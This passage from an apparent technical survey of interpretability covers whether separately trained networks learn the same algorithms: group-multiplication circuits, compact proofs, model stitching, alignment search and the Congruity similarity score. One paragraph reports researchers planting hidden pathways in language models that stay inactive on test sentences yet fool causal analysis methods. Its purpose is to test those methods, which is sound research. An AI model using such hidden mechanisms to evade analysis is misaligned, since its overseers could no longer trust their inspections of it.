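Chughtai and colleagues then trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination, and found signs of the same algorithm in all of them. But the irreps they learned varied. Of 50 MLPs trained on S5 from different seeds, most used two irreps, typically sign and standard, and some used more. Some learned five-row irreps or a second four-row one, called sign-standard, but none learned the six-row irrep. Transformers consistently learned fewer irreps than MLPs, despite having more weights. The sign irrep tended to come first, but the others didn't appear in strict order of size.

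The paper describes this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. Under strong universality, networks trained in similar ways all learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they follow common principles, but each network's particular features and circuits are somewhat arbitrary.

In terms of causal abstraction, weak universality means that networks share a coarse high-level model but not a finer one. A model that leaves the choice of irreps open could cover all 50 networks, while one with a variable for the sign of ab should fit only those that learned the sign irrep. Studying one network would then not reveal which irreps another uses, but it could reveal the list of irreps available to both. Chughtai and colleagues compare such a list to a periodic table.

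### A rival account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated the setup with 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 on S6, the group of 720 ways to reorder six things. They found no evidence that the networks looked up or multiplied matrices, except for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers. They noticed that the input a neuron received from each permutation took only a few distinct values, and that the permutations with the same value formed a coset.

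In S5, for example, the 24 permutations that don't move the card in place 5 form a subgroup, because doing any two of them in a row still leaves it there. Applying the same permutation after each of the 24 gives a coset. If that permutation moves the card from place 5 to place 1, the coset contains every permutation that does so.

One kind of neuron detects whether ab belongs to this coset. For the card in place 5 to reach place 1, b must move it to some place k, and a must move it from k to place 1. The neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to places 1 to 5. It takes the number for the place from which a moves a card to place 1, and subtracts the number for the place to which b moves the card from place 5. If the two places are the same, the result is 0. If b moves the card to place 2 but a keeps the card in place 1 where it is, the result is 4 − 2 = 2, and the neuron is active.

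ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. If either neuron is active, ab does not move the fifth card to place 1, and the activity lowers the scores of the 24 permutations that do. With five starting places and five destinations, 25 such tests are enough to eliminate every wrong answer.

More than 99.2% of the neurons took values at least partly organised by cosets. Removing the rest left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Stander and colleagues also altered the networks to test whether they would fail in the way the coset account predicts.

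| Change to the trained S5 networks | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the embeddings of a and b | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of the input from a or b alone | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

The last change also reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account explains why, because one neuron can then do what otherwise takes two. Stander and colleagues argued that the matrix account gives no reason to expect this reduction.

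These experiments are weaker evidence for cosets than they appear. They changed every neuron at once, so unlike an interchange intervention, they didn't test whether any particular neuron plays its proposed role. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later made the same changes to a network that could not have been using the coset method and got results in the same direction.

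The outputs can't settle the dispute either. Suppose a network scores each candidate c by counting how many of the 25 cosets contain both c and ab. That count is the number of cards that c and ab put in the same place, which is the standard irrep's score plus 1. The two accounts thus predict the same outputs for different reasons, like H1 and H2 for the sum of three digits. (The team that proposed approximate cosets for modular addition claims that they cover this case too.)

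### How the neurons fit together

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. In the example above, the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are not essential. Any five different numbers v₁ to v₅ will do, provided the neurons for all 25 combinations of start and destination use the same five. Each candidate c then gets a constant score minus the penalty

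$$\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{w(m)}-v_m\big), \qquad w=a^{-1}cb^{-1}.$$

Here w is the permutation that undoes b, applies c, and then undoes a. If c is the right answer, w leaves everything in place and the penalty is 0. Otherwise w rearranges the five numbers, so at least one place gets a larger number than before and the penalty is positive. With the values above, the penalty is 2 if w swaps two neighbours and 12 if w reverses the whole row.

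The inputs a and b affect the penalty only through w. A network that followed this scheme exactly would therefore treat all 14,400 pairs of inputs alike, and testing it on one pair would be enough.

The standard irrep's matrices shuffle five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues call a set of points that an irrep ρ shuffles a ρ-set. The circuit needs at least one neuron for every ordered pair of points, so the standard irrep needs 25. The sign-standard irrep's matrices also have four rows, but its smallest ρ-set has ten points, so it needs 100 neurons. This would explain why the 50 networks from 2023 learned the standard irrep more often. Ranking all the irreps by the size of their smallest ρ-set, but not by their number of rows, reproduces the order of how often those networks learned them.

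### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested their account on many networks using compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The idea is that anyone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this tests both how accurate and how simple an explanation is.

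Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They studied one network in detail and found that it pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. They then used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy for networks from 151 seeds. Trying all 16.8 million inputs took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per network and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof based on part of the explanation guaranteed 95.3% with about four million times fewer operations. Shorter proofs that relied on more of the explanation guaranteed about 70% or less, because a proof must assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. The 95.3% figure had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points across the seeds, so what they learned from one network carried over to the others.

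For the permutation networks, the procedure was as follows:

1. Label each neuron with its irrep and ρ-set, and use the labels to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the idealised network's margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the next highest. Because of the symmetry, this takes a single run.
3. For each pair of inputs, calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
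4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than that limit. The real network must get all of these right.

A mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. Checking with the explanation takes time that grows with the square of the group's size, while brute force, which tries every input, takes time that grows with the cube. On S5, checking with the explanation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

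### About half the networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, with an average accuracy of 100%. Their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. The average guarantee was 50.4%, but most guarantees were close to either 100% or 0%.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 departed from the explanation in at least one of two ways. In some networks, the neurons did not all use the same list of numbers v. These networks had larger weights and a higher loss, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. Some networks lacked neurons for some pairs of points. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, as one can estimate an integral from a limited number of points, but they didn't confirm this.

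The remaining 55 networks had an average guarantee of 91.7%, and the flawed networks contributed almost nothing to the overall average. About ten of the 55 fell short of 95% despite having no identified flaw.

A proof based on cosets alone gave an accuracy guarantee of 0% for every network. The coset account could still be true, because a low guarantee may only mean that the explanation is incomplete or the proof is crude, and Wu and colleagues say that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but it covers only ordinary inputs, not what happens after a swap.

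Every network in the study matched both earlier descriptions, with neurons that each used one irrep and took constant values on cosets. The fuller explanation, which also covers how the neurons combine, held for about 55% of the networks, so two chosen at random would both fit it only about 30% of the time. All the networks had the same design and task but started from different random weights. A researcher who studied only one network that fit could have explained it correctly and completely without learning that the same explanation was wrong for almost half of the others.

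### What determines the features

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tried to explain theoretically which irreps a network learns. It studied two-layer networks that square their neurons' inputs instead of using ReLU. It proved that, in a close approximation of early training, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irrep, together with its mirror-image partner if it has one. The random starting weights determine which irrep. In experiments on S4, more neurons settled on irreps with more rows, probably because larger matrices start with a larger share of the random weights.

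Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, analysed similar networks that start from extremely small weights and multiply k permutations at once. They found that these networks learn one irrep at a time, with a preference for smaller ones. If the inputs don't favour any irrep, the priority of an irrep with d rows is proportional to

$$d^{-(k-1)/2}.$$

A four-row irrep has half the priority of the sign irrep with two permutations, and one-sixteenth with five. Marchetti and colleagues call this a form of strong universality, and suggest that the order was hard to see in 2023 because the effect is small with two permutations.

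The two results are compatible, because one is that larger irreps get more neurons and the other is that networks learn smaller irreps earlier. The main S5 network from 2023 is consistent with both. It learned the sign irrep after about 250 passes through the training data and the standard irrep after about 50,000, but used 7 neurons for sign and 119 for standard. A preference for large irreps doesn't explain why none of the 50 networks learned the six-row irrep. The size of the ρ-sets explains this better. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still describes the choice of irreps as something researchers discover only after training.

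The new theory also supports part of the ρ-set account. Marchetti and colleagues note that the matrices in their solutions have essentially the structure that Wu and colleagues found in individual neurons. But He and colleagues' theorem on general groups describes each neuron separately, and the flaws in the S5 networks were in how their neurons fit together.

Models trained on longer sequences of permutations differ more between seeds. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. Some models combined neighbouring permutations, then combined the results, and so on. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which is the information in the sign irrep, and computed the rest of the answer separately. Changing only the order of the training data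 could switch a model from one method to the other.

GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models that had already trained on ordinary text tended to combine neighbouring permutations, while those that had not tended to start with whether the permutation was odd or even. Model size made little difference. The evidence comes from replacing activations and from probes, and the researchers caution that the patterns they looked for are necessary but not sufficient for either method. Models that started with odd or even generally failed at shorter sequence lengths than those that combined neighbours.

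## Swapping activity between networks

Most of the tests so far compared each network with an algorithm that a researcher wrote. Researchers can also compare two networks directly by putting activity from one into the other and checking how the second network responds.

### Model stitching

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general test of whether networks are alike. It works as follows:

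1. Take two trained networks, a sender and a receiver, and freeze their weights.
2. Choose a layer. Keep the sender's layers up to that point and the receiver's layers after it.
3. Join the two halves with a small new layer, called the stitch, which is usually a linear map.
4. Train only the stitch, on the original task.
5. Compare the error of the stitched network with the receiver's own error. The difference is the stitching penalty.

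Bansal and colleagues described two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every network has its own internals, incompatible with those of the others. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after the first line of Tolstoy's novel, all successful networks end up with roughly the same internals. Their results favoured the second. Stitching added at most about 3% error between image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and at most about 5% between a classifier trained with labels and one trained without them. A sender that had trained on more data could improve a weaker receiver. As a control, they stitched an untrained network into a trained one. The added error was high, especially at later layers, so the stitch was not learning the task by itself.

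Language models of different sizes can also be stitched, though performance suffers. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained the stitch to reproduce the receiver's activity. With GPT-2 Small as sender and GPT-2 Medium as receiver, the stitched model had a loss of 3.08 (lower is better), about the same as Small alone (3.07) and worse than Medium alone (2.77). With Gemma-2-2B as sender and the larger Gemma-2-9B as receiver, the loss was 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

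### Why a stitch can join different algorithms

The adding networks N1 and N2 show how stitching can succeed between networks that work differently. N1's two neurons store a + b and c, N2's store a and b + c, and each network adds its two neurons to get the output. A stitch from N2 to N1 can add N2's two values, put the total in N1's first neuron and put 0 in the second. On the input (1,2,3), N2 stores (1, 5), the stitch produces (6, 0), and N1 outputs 6. The stitched network gives the correct output on every input, so the stitching penalty is zero, even though the network never computes a + b.

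N1 normally has several states that lead to an output of 6, including (3, 3) and (1, 5), but the stitch only has to produce one of them. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of stitching, because a stitch can succeed with one usable state per output without capturing the other variation in the receiver.

He also points out that a stitch can draw on activity the sender doesn't use. N4's four neurons hold a, b + c, b and 0, and the network never uses the third. A stitch can add the third neuron to the first to get a + b, and subtract it from the second to get c. N1 then receives exactly the values it would have computed itself, even though N4 works nothing like N1.

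Real networks behave in similar ways. Hernandez, Dangovski and Lu (2022), in *Model Stitching*, got high accuracy even when they fed activity from a late layer of the sender into a much earlier layer of the receiver. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained some networks to recognise handwritten digits by shape and others to recognise background colours. They then trained stitches on images in which each digit always had the same colour. They could successfully stitch the colour networks into a digit network at every layer they tried.

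Information about shape could have leaked through the colour networks, so Smith and colleagues also removed the digits from the images. The stitch now had to match each of ten colours with one of ten digit labels. The stitched network scored 100% at every layer, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task.

Smith and colleagues also replaced the sender with random noise, arranged in one cluster per class. When they fed this noise into an ImageNet classifier before its third block of layers, the classifier gave the intended label 96.6% of the time, compared with less than 5% before the first or second block. They think these stitches worked because the activity was well clustered, so the stitch only had to move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the right label. Accuracy fell when they added noise that blurred the clusters together.

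These results remove the main reason for concluding that Bansal and colleagues' networks were the same inside, though they don't show that the networks were different. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because the search may have missed a map that would have worked. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, a 2025 paper, traces the false matches to invariances, changes to an input that a network ignores. A colour network ignores shape and a digit network ignores colour, but ordinary stitching doesn't test whether either invariance is preserved.

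### One rotation for each network

Grant's method, Model Alignment Search (MAS), combines stitching with DAS. It learns a rotation for each network that takes its activity into a common coordinate system, where the first k coordinates should have the same meaning in every network. To put activity from network B into network A, the experimenter takes these steps:

1. Run A on a base input and B on a source input, and record the activity of each.
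2. Rotate each network's activity with that network's own rotation. (Each rotation also has a scale factor, in case one network's activity is larger than the other's.)
3. Replace the first k coordinates of A's activity with B's, and keep the rest of A's.
4. Undo A's rotation and let A finish.
5. Compare A's output with the output that the high-level causal model predicts.

In the notation used earlier for DAS, with R now including the scale factor, the new activity is

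$$h_A^{*} = R_A^{-1}\big(P_0 R_A\,h_{A,\text{base}} + P_1 R_B\,h_{B,\text{source}}\big).$$

For example, N1 and N3 both store S, but N3 stores it at an angle. Replacing the 3 in N3's rotated activity on (1,2,3) with the 9 from N1's run on (4,5,7) makes N3 output 12, as H1 predicts.

MAS trains the rotations on swaps in all four directions: from A to B, from B to A, and within each network. The loss is the average over all four,

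$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac14\big(\mathcal{L}_{A\to A}+\mathcal{L}_{A\to B}+\mathcal{L}_{B\to A}+\mathcal{L}_{B\to B}\big),$$

where each term measures the gap between the receiving network's output and the prediction. The swaps within a network encourage its rotation to separate the activity that affects behaviour from the activity that doesn't. Grant then calculates the IIA in each direction on new swaps and reports the worst one, so two networks can't pass on the strength of a match that works only one way.

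A stitch normally works for one sender and one receiver, so comparing ten networks in both directions takes 90 stitches. MAS would need only ten rotations, one per network, although Grant tested it only on pairs of networks.

MAS is stricter than stitching, but it can still give false positives. The direction in N4 that falsely appeared to carry S works just as well when the new value comes from N1, so MAS would indicate that N1 and N4 share S. Grant acknowledges that the method isn't guaranteed to remove irrelevant activity.

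The choice of high-level model matters as much as it does for DAS. In many of his experiments, Grant used a single variable, Full, for everything in the network's state that affects its behaviour. After Full is swapped, the receiver should continue as the sender would have. N1 and N2 would pass this test, since a suitable rotation isolates the total, a + b + c, in both. The test is harder for a counting network, where the swapped state has to produce the right tokens for the rest of the sequence.

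### Correlation and causal transfer

Grant applied MAS to GRUs and two-layer transformers that had learned the multi-object counting task. He compared the results with two correlational measures, which record activity without changing it. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates how different each pair of recorded states is within one network, does the same for the other network, and correlates the two sets of differences. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the networks' patterns of similarity in a related way. If X and Y are the activity of two networks on the same inputs, the simplest version of CKA is

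$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)\rVert^2}{\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(X)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(Y)\rVert},$$

where Cov is a table of covariances and the bars mean the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Over all 1,000 inputs, the adding networks N1 and N3 have a CKA of 1, as they should, because they differ only by a rotation. N1 and N2 score 0.60, and N1 and N4 score 0.63. N4 scores higher than N2 only because of its third neuron, which it never uses. Bansal and colleagues described the opposite effect, where adding a thousand useless random features to a network lowers its CKA without changing anything that matters.

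In Grant's experiments, swapping either the embeddings or the hidden states worked well between GRUs that differed only in random seed. But RSA gave the embeddings a low score, partly because it used a rank correlation. An ordinary correlation on the same data was close to 1.

The comparison of GRUs with transformers is more informative. Swapping activity between them gave a low IIA, while RSA and CKA suggested considerably more similarity between their hidden states. We should expect a low IIA because these transformers recount the tokens at every step instead of carrying the count forward. A transformer's hidden state can still contain information that correlates with a GRU's count. So the correlational measures may have accurately reflected what the states contain, but they couldn't show whether later steps depend on it.

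Swaps between the two architectures did work when Grant replaced every embedding up to some point in the sequence. This is a much easier test, because an embedding only identifies a token, and the task has just seven kinds of token.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed two-layer linear networks mathematically and found that two networks can have similar activity without computing similar functions, and can compute similar functions without having similar activity. But networks that are robust to noise in their weights must represent their inputs in ways specific to the task. Correlational measures might therefore be more informative about such networks.

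Grant also compared how much activity each method had to move between GRUs. DAS and MAS needed as few as four of the 128 dimensions. A stitch worked almost perfectly with rank two, passing the receiver only two numbers, which are enough to convey how many responses remain and whether the trigger has appeared. The stitch then overwrites the receiver's entire state, whereas MAS leaves most of it in place and so has to replace everything there that would contradict the new count.

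### The same variable in different codes

Two networks can share a variable without storing it in the same way. Suppose network N5 stores a count of n as activity n, and N6 stores it as n². DAS would find Count in both with an IIA of 100%. In N6, for example, replacing an activity of 4 with 9 changes the count from 2 to 3. But if we move a count of 4 from N5 into N6, the activity of 4 represents a count of 2 there. Rescaling doesn't help, because multiplying N5's activity by 4 would fix a count of 4, but a count of 3 would arrive as 12 instead of 9.

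Grant found evidence of such differences between GRUs trained on different tasks. He used the multi-object task and two variants, Modulo and Rounding. In Modulo, the number of responses is the remainder after dividing the number of demonstration tokens by 4. In Rounding, it is the number of demonstration tokens rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. DAS could align the GRUs trained on each task with a high-level model that has a single number variable. When Grant used MAS to move the number between networks trained on different tasks, the IIAs were lower.

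The networks still share an abstraction, because that doesn't require them to encode the variable in the same way. MAS tests the stronger claim that they also share a code. If two networks share only a variable, an explanation of one also describes the other, but a probe that reads the count correctly in one may get it wrong in the other. Whether the codes count as different also depends on which maps are allowed, since a map that could take square roots would make N5 and N6 match perfectly.

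The Modulo result could also arise because the networks store different variables. A Modulo network only needs to count 0, 1, 2, 3 and start again, so it may store 2 and 6 in the same way. If so, swapping its activity into a multi-object network wouldn't transfer the exact count, and the worst-direction score would be low even if swaps in the other direction worked. Rounding is better evidence for a difference in code, because a Rounding network has to keep the exact count until the trigger appears.

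Networks trained on different tasks can also share a code. Grant trained GRUs on arithmetic problems such as "3 4 + 3 = 7 , + 11 = 18 , − 5 = 13", where the first number is how many operations follow. These networks have to track both the number of remaining operations and the running total. Swapping the count in the multi-object GRUs with the number of remaining operations worked, but swapping it with the running total was less successful. Limiting the running total to numbers from 1 to 10 improved the second swap a lot, though it still worked less well than the first. These networks therefore seem to use one code for counting in single steps and another for arithmetic.

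### Fine-tuned language models and too few seeds

Grant's largest test used copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. He trained some copies further on toxic text and others on non-toxic text, then swapped their activity at every position up to a chosen point. The score was the share of later tokens that matched the sender's. Toxic models matched each other better than they matched non-toxic ones, but non-toxic models didn't match each other significantly better than they matched toxic ones.

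Grant suggests that comparisons with known models could help diagnose misaligned ones. The result provides little evidence about universality, because all the copies started from the same trained model, which could explain their similarity.

The experiments also used very few networks. Grant trained two seeds for each counting task, with two more for comparisons within a task, and three language models of each kind. Three models give only three pairs, and each pair shares a model with each of the others. In the study of permutation networks, an explanation that worked for one network failed for almost half of the hundred tested. Two to four seeds would probably not reveal a split like that. The experiments show that MAS can detect differences, but not how often separately trained networks agree.

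### Activity outside its normal range

Swaps between networks may be even more likely than swaps within one to produce unnatural activity, because the sender's values may have a different spread from the receiver's. To reduce the problem within single networks, Grant and colleagues added a penalty that Grant had developed for MAS. It pulls the activity after a swap towards the average of normal states that have the variable values the swap should produce. In a test on artificial data, the penalty reduced the distance to normal activity from 0.032 to 0.007 while IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting rotations also worked better on classes that the search had not used. However, Grant and colleagues warn that being closer to normal activity doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

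Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave a good reason for that warning. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, but a swap could activate them. On a pronoun task, two common measures of distance from normal activity did worse than chance at identifying the swaps that succeeded through these pathways, because those swaps tended to be closer to normal activity than the others.

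DAS also found the planted pathways readily. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of its successes relied mainly on them, except when the pathway kept every neuron within its normal range. MAS optimises its rotations in much the same way, so it may have the same weakness. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5% by penalising unusual activity in later layers instead of where the swap is made.

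The problem was much rarer in models without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful swaps in GPT-2 and Pythia relied on individual neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that normally carry the information.

### Moving interventions between language models

Researchers have also transferred steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activity to push its output towards some property. This test is less disruptive than replacing activity, because it leaves most of the receiving model's own state in place. Chen and colleagues took vectors from Gemma-2-2B that change the language of a response and added them to Gemma-2-9B's activity. The transferred vectors worked about as well as the larger model's own vectors for some languages and hardly at all for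 others. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights mostly had similar effects in the 8-billion-weight version.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that steering tests what a direction does in the receiving model, so successful steering doesn't show that the two models represent the concept identically.

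Replacing activity outright can fail even when the translation looks excellent. Zhang and Xin (2026) trained a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, the receiver, in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*. The translated activity had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the receiver's own, where 1 means that both point in the same direction. The table shows how often the receiver's response contained the right answer after different replacements.

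| Activity in the receiver's layer | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Its own, with no replacement | 8.8% |
| Its own, removed and put back | 8.8% |
| Translated from the smaller model | 0.3% |
| Translated and rescaled to normal size | 0.8% |
| Translated from the wrong question | 0.6% |

The receiver was already poor at the task, but the drop is too large to be noise. Putting the receiver's own activity back did not hurt its performance, so the procedure didn't cause the drop. The size of the translated activity wasn't the main problem either, since rescaling it barely helped.

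*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. Three pairs of models had detectably similar activity, but transferring activity during text generation worked for only one pair. Mistral-7B showed no measurable effect, even though it had some of the best scores for translated activity.

These failures don't prove that the models compute differently. Zhang and Xin trained their map to match the receiver's activity, not to preserve its answers, and a small error in a direction that later layers depend on can change those answers more than a large error elsewhere. Training the map on the receiver's output would address this but would also bring back the false matches that Smith and colleagues found.

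## Comparing networks without naming their algorithm

Model stitching doesn't require anyone to know what a network computes, but it can join networks that work differently. DAS and MAS are stricter, but the experimenter has to write down a high-level causal model first. That is practical for adding digits or counting tokens, but nobody knows how to write such a model for most of what a language model does. Sun and Toneva proposed a method to test whether two networks share an algorithm that nobody has identified.

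### Equivalent if the same networks implement both

Sun and Toneva call a high-level causal model an interpretation of a network if it is a causal abstraction of the network's circuit, and they call the circuit an implementation of that interpretation. They consider two interpretations equivalent if they have the same implementations. H1 and H2, the two models for adding three digits, are not equivalent because the network N1 implements H1 but not H2. A model that stores a + b is equivalent to one that stores 2(a + b) and halves it later, as long as the alignment map is allowed to rescale a variable.

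The principle addresses the finding by Méloux and colleagues that several programs can fit one network. If one team explains a network with program P and another explains a second network with program Q, the networks seem to differ, even though both programs might fit both networks. Sun and Toneva therefore compare sets of implementations instead of single explanations.

Nobody can list every implementation of an unknown algorithm, so the method samples some and compares their activity. Sun and Toneva explain the intuition behind it in slides about the work. If two networks share an interpretation, suitable changes to one should make its activity look like the other's.

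### The Congruity algorithm

The method, called Congruity, takes two networks and a number of rounds, n, and works as follows:

1. Set a running count, s, to 0.
2. In each round, draw two versions of the first network, h₁ and h₁*, by altering parts that lie outside its circuit. Draw h₂ and h₂* from the second network in the same way.
3. Run these versions on the same inputs and record the activity in their layers.
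4. Compare the distance from h₁ to h₁* with the distance from h₁ to h₂. If h₁* is at least as close as h₂, add 1 to s.
5. Make the same comparison from the other side, and add 1 to s if h₂* is at least as close to h₂ as h₁ is.
6. After n rounds, return the score

$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

The distance measures how badly a linear map translates one network's activity into the other's. If H₁ and H₂ are the recorded activity of two networks, with all layers joined together, it is

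$$d_{\text{repr}} = \max\Big(\inf_{\lVert A\rVert\le 1}\lVert AH_1-H_2\rVert,\ \inf_{\lVert B\rVert\le 1}\lVert H_1-BH_2\rVert\Big).$$

The formula finds the best map in each direction, A and B, and keeps the larger of the two errors. The maps may rotate or shrink activity but not stretch it.

If all four versions come from the same set of implementations, a network's own variant is no more likely than the other network to be closer. Each comparison then adds 1 to s about half the time, so s/n and the score are both about 1. If the own variant is always closer, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

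Suppose that in one round the distance between two versions of network A is 0.30, the distance between two versions of network B is 0.40, and the distance from A to B is 0.35. The two versions of A are closer to each other than A is to B, which adds 1. The two versions of B are farther apart than A and B are, which adds nothing. The table shows invented totals after ten such rounds for A and three other networks.

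| Pair | A's own variant closer | Other network's own variant closer | s/n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| A and C | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| A and D | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last row shows a fault in the score. The pair gets a perfect score even though A's variants are always closer to each other than to D's, which makes the two sets easy to tell apart. This can happen when A's variants are tightly clustered and D's are widely scattered. If the distance is 0.1 between A's variants, 0.9 between D's and 0.5 from A's to D's, for example, the two directions cancel out. Reporting the two proportions separately would solve the problem, and would matter most when comparing a small network with a large one that has many more spare parts to alter.

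### Six ways to recognise a permutation

Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on networks whose algorithms they had chosen. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers, each from 1 to 10, contains every number exactly once.

They wrote six algorithms to check whether a list of ten numbers includes all ten possible values. Four begin by sorting the list. One of these then checks whether odd and even numbers alternate, which happens in the sorted list only if no value is missing or repeated. The other two look for repeats without sorting, since ten numbers with no repeats must include all ten values. One of them replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any two counts are the same.

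They wrote the algorithms in RASP, a programming language whose programs convert directly into transformer weights. For each algorithm, they then trained 100 more transformers to respond to interventions as the converted one did. These networks had two to six layers and were 32 to 2,048 numbers wide. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so it was hard to tell from their answers which algorithm they used.

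Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The 0.43 covers a four-by-four block of comparisons, which may include comparisons of each algorithm with itself. If it does, and those four scores were perfect, the average between different sorting algorithms was only about 0.24.

Either figure makes sense as a sign of partial agreement. A high-level model with the sorted list as its only intermediate variable would fit all four sorting algorithms, which differ only in what they do after sorting. This result supports Sun and Toneva's suggestion that Congruity could measure degrees of similarity.

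This is the best evidence for the method, because the right answers were known and the networks varied a lot in size. But these variants were newly trained networks, whereas for language models Sun and Toneva altered parts of an existing network. That produces much less variety, and they did not calibrate the score for such variants.

### GPT-2 and Pythia on one task

The language models did indirect object identification, completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to". Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found nearly the same circuit in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found a similar algorithm in Pythia models of different sizes. Sun and Toneva concluded from these studies that GPT-2 and Pythia models solve the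 task differently, and tested whether Congruity would distinguish them.

They altered attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a transformer. For a sentence where John gives something to Mary, they replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its output on a version with the names swapped. They made ten variants of each model this way and compared activity on 200 sentences.

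The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between families. Pythia-2.8B counted as equivalent to Pythia-160M, even though it has more than fifteen times as many weights.

Two pairs of models broke the pattern. Pythia-160M was unusually similar to GPT-2 Medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 Small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but suggest subtle similarities in the heads that copy the name. The models' shapes can't be the reason, because they would predict the opposite pairs. Pythia-160M has the same width and number of layers as GPT-2 Small, and Pythia-410M has the same as GPT-2 Medium. The boundary between the families may be less clear than Sun and Toneva assumed. Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium has a head that helps by making the repeated name less likely, and Tigges and colleagues found heads with a similar effect in Pythia. That might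 explain the first exception but not the second.

A bigger problem is that the families differ in more than their circuits. The Pythia models all share a design and a training set, which could make their activity similar whatever algorithm they use. A score that detected only this similarity would produce the same two groups. To rule that out, we would need models from one family that use different algorithms. The GPT-2 models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained on sequences of permutations would be ideal, because they shared a design and a task but each learned one of two algorithms.

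### Parts of speech and punctuation

Sun and Toneva also used Congruity to compare two tasks within GPT-2, hoping to explain a complicated task through a simpler one. The simple task was to label words by part of speech. For example, after "tree:noun; run:verb; quick:adverb; fluffy:", the model should produce "adjective". They found ten attention heads that mattered most for this task, then compared the circuit's activity with the model's activity while it predicted the next token in 100 sentences from the web.

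The score over all tokens was 0.48. It was about the same for articles and prepositions, whose choice often depends on meaning. It was clearly higher for full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, and for closing brackets and quotation marks. It was only slightly higher for other punctuation and opening brackets.

Sun and Toneva expected this pattern because they thought predicting the end of a sentence or a closing bracket depends mostly on grammar. But they point out that a very simple transformer can predict closing brackets from a short pattern of earlier tokens. Such a network wouldn't need to identify parts of speech, so the high score for brackets needs another explanation.

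The 0.48 for all tokens also makes the scores hard to interpret. It compares one narrow skill with next-token prediction in general, yet it is higher than the average among the sorting algorithms, which share an important step. Scores from experiments with different kinds of variants are probably not on the same scale.

### Interpretive compression and the two bounds

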